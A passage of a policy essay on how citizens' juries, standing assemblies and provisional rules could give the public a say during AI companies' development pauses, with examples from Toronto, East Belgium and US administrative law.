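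These figures apply when the pause postpones the decision itself. If a company delays its decision to start a training run by six weeks, the public gains six weeks. But some windows for deliberation close when AI reaches a dangerous level, whatever the company has decided, and a partial pause may hardly delay that. Lifland's group modelled a six-week delay to a pretraining run while other research continued. Dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two or three days later, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

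Waiting periods work better in the same model because they apply repeatedly. If companies observed a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work would arrive about four weeks later. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on a model that nobody can test yet. They still suggest that people should ask which activities a pause would stop and which would continue.

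Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days each time a company trains a significantly more capable model, to slow AI self-improvement. The wait is also long enough for a six-week jury, so a legislature could require one to meet during it with little added delay. Since new models arrive every few months, one jury would often follow closely after another, and organisers would need to reuse the evidence and have a pool of members ready.

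### Rivals who do not pause

A company that pauses alone may fall behind those that don't. Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would prefer slowing down together to both continuing. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

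An agreed trigger can change this calculation because each company can commit to stop at a given threshold on the condition that its competitors make the same commitment and evaluators can confirm that they are keeping it. The promise requires almost no sacrifice until a model reaches the threshold. While nobody knows who will reach it first, companies can accept the promise whether they expect to be ahead or behind. Competition law is an obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

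The US government has been unwilling to slow AI down. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused the proposed slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese leader Xi Jinping called Amodei's appeal a "Cold War playbook". The White House has still set up a hotline with China for AI incidents, and its voluntary accord with AI companies encourages outside scrutiny similar to embedded evaluators, though neither measure commits anyone to stop.

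The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes the G20 countries will reach an agreement at a summit in November 2027, but admits that the world cannot wait that long to act. The summit is almost a year after the deadline in the call for red lines. If the shorter forecasts are right, an international trigger therefore seems unlikely to exist in time.

If China does not join a pause, the American lead limits how long the pause can last. If the lead is six to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, American companies could wait three months for a jury and still be ahead, but a year-long pause could use up the whole lead. Someone who thinks the lead matters more than anything else will reject even three months. Lifland instead concludes from the same figures that the United States should pause early to show China it is serious about an agreement, because the slowdown he thinks necessary is far longer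 than the lead allows.

Citizens deliberating about whether to pause would face this disagreement. They have no special knowledge of Chinese AI, but they can say how much of a lead they would give up for a given reduction in risk, which neither the companies nor the White House has asked them.

### Pauses without deliberation

The companies gained several weeks by pausing in 2026, but the public didn't use that time. OpenAI did not disclose its first pause until it was over, and did not announce the end of its second in advance. Amodei's essay about Anthropic's longer delay came out on 30 November, too late for a six-week jury to report before January. The staff who did the security work knew what the pause was for, but no public body had a mandate, a budget or a question to answer.

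Amodei says the question about slowing down was always what people would do with the extra time. He asked this about safety research, but it applies equally to public deliberation. The people who set a trigger could answer it by specifying in advance what question a jury will consider and who will run the jury, and by requiring the company to announce a pause on the day it begins.

If the pause ends after three months regardless, a company that dislikes public scrutiny has a reason to delay the evidence until time runs out. If it ends only when the jury has reported, the company has a reason to hand over the evidence quickly, but also to rush the jury. An independent operator should therefore set the timetable, with a final date after which a court or regulator decides whether the company or the organisers caused the delay.

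## Standing assemblies and provisional decisions

A pause gives a citizens' jury time to deliberate only if someone has already arranged the jury. One way to prepare is to keep trained citizens on call. Another is to let officials decide immediately but have the decision lapse unless a slower process confirms it.

### Toronto and East Belgium

In September 2015 Toronto's planning department wrote to 12,000 randomly chosen households seeking volunteers for a new advisory panel, and more than 500 people volunteered. The city chose 28 of them by lot to serve for two years. According to the City of Toronto's *Summary of Results from the Toronto Planning Review Panel Meeting* (2017), the members first spent 40 hours over four Saturdays learning about planning from 17 guest speakers. They then met for a full day about every two months. Česnulaitytė counts 11 of these meetings by 2017, but the city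 counts 12.

On 2 April 2016 the panel considered two subjects. In the morning an official presented draft guidelines for street design, two outside specialists commented, and members questioned all three before deliberating. They agreed that the guidelines should put more emphasis on accessibility, such as textured surfaces for people with impaired sight. In the afternoon they discussed a plan for the city centre. Staff wrote a summary that every member could edit, and members could add individual comments. One member objected that the plan for the centre did not specify whose interests it served.

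If all 11 meetings covered two subjects, the panel advised on 22 subjects in 15 days, including the training. Separate four-day juries would have needed 88 days. But the panel was commenting on officials' drafts, and half a day is too short for most groups to write detailed recommendations of their own.

East Belgium, a small German-speaking region with its own parliament, has a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people who serve for 18 months. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* reports that the council meets monthly. The council chooses a topic, convenes a separate assembly of 25 to 50 randomly selected residents to make recommendations, and monitors what politicians do with those recommendations.

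This process is slow. Mehr Demokratie's *You can never do enough for integration* gives the dates for one assembly on integrating immigrants. The council chose the topic on 21 January 2023, eight months after asking the public for suggestions. The assembly's 28 members met five times, starting in April, and delivered their recommendations on 21 June. Parliament published its opinion 20 weeks later.

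The difference is that Toronto kept the people who deliberated, while East Belgium keeps the people who organise the deliberation.

| Phase | Toronto | East Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Official commitment and staff | Arranged once | Arranged once, by law |
| Choice of question | Needed each time | Needed each time |
| Recruitment | Once every two years | Needed for each assembly |
| General training | Once every two years | Needed for each assembly |
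| Evidence on the question | Needed each time | Needed each time |
| Meetings | About half a day per subject | Several sessions over about three months |
| Official response | Needed each time | Needed each time |

The permanence of East Belgium's assembly system helps more after the deliberation. Parliament must debate the recommendations at least twice within a year, according to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026). In 2022 an assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

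Following up on an assembly takes a lot of work. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the region originally planned one to three assemblies a year but cut this to about one a year because the staff and council could not follow up on several at once. A panel on AI would be busier, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone made at least six decisions in the second half of 2026 that might have called for an assembly.

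A standing body also has to survive elections. In January 2019 Madrid gave 49 randomly chosen residents the power to send citizens' proposals to a local referendum. The city government changed that May, and by the following February politicians and civil servants had replaced the residents. East Belgium's parties voted unanimously for a law that makes the assemblies compulsory, and Velghe and colleagues credit that law with preventing the same thing there.

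### What an on-call AI panel would need

No government or AI company appears to have a citizens' panel it can summon within days. The closest proposal is in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026). A hundred Americans chosen by lot would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing. They would select three model constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public, and AI companies would have to use one of the three to qualify for certain federal contracts. If advances in AI made a constitution inadequate, the government's AI testing institute could reconvene the members, but to amend the constitution rather than to judge an incident.

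Other plans are less developed. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a one-day event with 99 participants led to a recommendation for a permanent British assembly on AI. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that planned to start discussing AI in early 2026. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include public deliberation in international AI governance, was still designing community assemblies that September. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries on topics such as safety and economic change, and claims that they could reconvene very quickly. The European panels it cites show that people can deliberate across borders, but not that they can do so at short notice.

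Suppose a panel has 30 trained members. Organisers take two days to write the question and collect the new evidence, then members meet for four days and finish their report in one more. D is then one week, which fits inside a ten-day window even if nobody expected the question. Such a panel could have advised OpenAI during its 11-day pause in September 2026 if the company had convened it on the first day. The two days of preparation are a guess, though. Nearly all the processes in the OECD's data needed at least five weeks, and nobody has measured how much of that a trained panel could skip.

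Members would also have to be available. If 70% can come at two days' notice, organisers need about 43 people on call to fill 30 seats, and more to keep the group representative, because people with flexible jobs would come more easily than nurses or parents of small children. Chwalisz's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* recommends paid leave from work, as many countries provide for jury service.

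Rotation keeps members from turning into professional politicians. East Belgium originally planned to replace a third of the council every six months. With 18-month terms, at least two thirds of a panel would then always have six months' experience. But knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. At the rates METR and others measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow more than 20-fold, and perhaps 70-fold, during one term. Members would therefore need regular briefings as well as initial training.

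The need for confidentiality does not necessarily rule out a citizen panel. American federal grand juries consist of 16 to 23 ordinary citizens who hear evidence in secret, often over many months, and decide whether to bring criminal charges. But grand juries also show how people who control the evidence can gain control of a panel. The prosecutor chooses what a grand jury hears, no defence lawyer responds, and grand juries have seldom refused to bring charges. Refusals are rare partly because prosecutors tend to drop weak cases, but an AI company that was the only one to brief a panel would have the same control over what it heard.

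Choosing members by lot stops a company from filling the panel with its friends, but it does not protect members from the influence of the same few experts over 18 months. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training material, so companies competing for contracts could help teach the people who set the conditions. Participedia, a wiki on public participation, reports that in Toronto the city chose the speakers and topics, with some input from members. East Belgium's assemblies are more independent. They word their own question and select the experts they hear, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*.

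An AI panel should have the same rights and be run by an office independent of the company and the government, as Chwalisz recommends for public deliberation in general. It also needs someone who knows the confidential facts and will argue against the company. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could do this, but Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and use the companies' risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which every hunter does best by staying with the group but may leave to catch a hare if he doubts that the others will stay. In their view, slowing down requires a witness whom all sides trust, and a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments could be that witness.

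A panel with only a week would do best on a narrow question. Like a trial jury, it could hear from the company and a critic, then decide whether the company had met the safety standard it promised. Asking the panel to write that standard in the same week would be much less realistic.

### Landemore's three tiers

For larger questions, Landemore proposed in August 2026 that the public start with a quick answer and improve it. She wants a global constitution for AI, which people would produce in three tiers:

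1. AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI ask huge numbers of users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. This produces an interim draft within months.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

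Landemore fears that time may run out before any assembly can meet, but the interim draft would at least be available then. Meta set a precedent for the online discussions in 2022, when it ran a forum where nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality.

Whether the interim draft would be legitimate enough to use depends partly on who answers. Roughly a billion people use ChatGPT each month, about an eighth of humanity. Even if they all agreed, everyone else might not. Organisers could check by putting the same questions to a few thousand randomly chosen people who do not use these systems. Landemore also proposes reporting the results by region, so that a global average does not hide disagreements over issues such as privacy.

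She accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy. She compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and which later generations corrected. The comparison supports improving a flawed text, but it also shows how long correction can take. The US Constitution came into force in 1789 but did not guarantee women the vote until 1920.

The first tier, like Anthropic's interviews, would involve no deliberation among users. Landemore suggests having several companies' models debate the summary's wording. This might leave a record of rejected positions, which would at least make the summary easier to check.

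The draft therefore seems good enough to guide a decision that people can undo, particularly if the alternative is a company consulting nobody. For instance, if large majorities in every region, including people who do not use chatbots, opposed letting AI impersonate real people, a company could reasonably ban it while the discussions continued. The draft would be much too weak to authorise something permanent. Landemore hopes that the slower tiers will take over before anyone treats the draft as settled, but nothing in the plan makes the draft expire if those tiers never happen.

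### Rules first, comments afterwards

American law lets federal agencies issue some rules before consulting the public. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency can skip this step for "good cause", for example when the delay would be impracticable or against the public interest. It may then issue an interim final rule, which applies immediately, and invite comments afterwards.

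In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined rules published between 2003 and 2010. Agencies had skipped the proposal stage for about 35% of major rules, those with the largest economic effects. In the office's sample of 123 such rules, agencies asked for comments afterwards on 77 and responded to them on 51, or about 41% of the sample. When agencies responded, they often changed the rule.

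This is fairly good evidence that later review can improve a rushed decision, and that officials often neglect that review once the rule is in force. The office did not find that all the unreviewed rules were bad. Sometimes Congress had left the agency little choice about what the rule said. The comment process was also a consultation, so people without a lawyer or lobbyist probably had less influence.

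A deadline can make it harder for officials to neglect a provisional decision. When the US government issues an emergency standard to protect workers from a grave danger, the law requires it to complete a permanent standard within six months. A similar law for AI could require a citizens' jury to examine each urgent decision and officials to respond, all within six months. If the jury took 19 weeks, officials would have about seven weeks to respond.

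### Ackerman's escalating majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed stricter limits on the emergency powers that governments claim after terrorist attacks. The president could act alone for only a week or two, after which the powers would lapse unless Congress approved them by a simple majority. Congress would then have to renew them every two months, by 60% the first time, 70% the second and 80% from then on. In a legislature of 100, opponents would need 50 votes to end the powers at the first vote, but only 21 once the threshold reached 80%.

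Ackerman's escalator is meant to keep temporary powers from becoming permanent. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it annually for more than 45 years. Under the escalator, the person who holds a power could not renew it, and it would lapse without a vote to renew it. However, a fifth of the legislature could end powers that the country still needed. Legislators might also vote for renewal every time because they fear being blamed for another attack.

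Under Ackerman's rule, an emergency measure lapses unless growing majorities support it, so applying the rule to AI requires deciding which measure counts as the emergency one. If it is a government order to stop training, a failed vote lets the company resume. If it is permission to use a risky model, a failed vote ends that permission. The choice is clear for governments, because their emergency powers depart from citizens' normal rights. For AI, people disagree about whether companies are normally free to build what they like or need permission.

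### A decision people can undo and one they cannot

In the first of two invented cases, a new AI model finds flaws in hospital software faster than any earlier tool. Hospitals are under attack, and a regulator has five days to decide whether 200 hospitals may use the model. The regulator allows access for 60 days. The model runs on the company's computers, so the company can switch off access at any time.

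A 19-week jury begins work on the day of the approval. It will report on day 133, so access must be renewed twice, on days 60 and 120. An on-call panel of 30 people votes on each renewal under Ackerman's rule, which requires 16 votes the first time and 18 the second. If only 17 members support the second renewal, access ends 13 days before the jury reports, even though most of the panel wanted to continue. The regulator can restore access if the jury approves, so the mistake would be disruptive but reversible.

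The arrangement works because R, the period in which people can revise the decision, is long. It might still fail, because after four months hospitals may have dismissed the staff who used to do the work, and the company will have customers it wants to keep. The regulator could reduce the pressure to continue access by requiring hospitals to keep a fallback and by making access end automatically unless the panel votes to extend it.

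In the second case, a company wants to publish a similar model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run a copy. It has ten days to decide before a rival's launch. Permission that expires after 60 days would not help, since strangers would already have copies. R is zero. The on-call panel could report in time, but the 19-week jury could not, and no later majority could recall the model. Review afterwards might lead to a fine or a better rule for the next release.

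The provisional decision should therefore be to withhold the weights, because the company can still publish them later. In the meantime, it could give researchers supervised access. Delay can also become the default, so the regulator should set a date for a final decision. Companies will be tempted to describe their preferred option as reversible. The on-call panel could judge whether it is, since that question is narrow enough for it.

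Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If attackers had disabled hospital equipment and publishing the model were the only way for enough defenders to respond, patients could die during the delay. No provisional decision would then be safe, and the public could influence the choice only through principles it had agreed on beforehand or a panel that could meet within hours.
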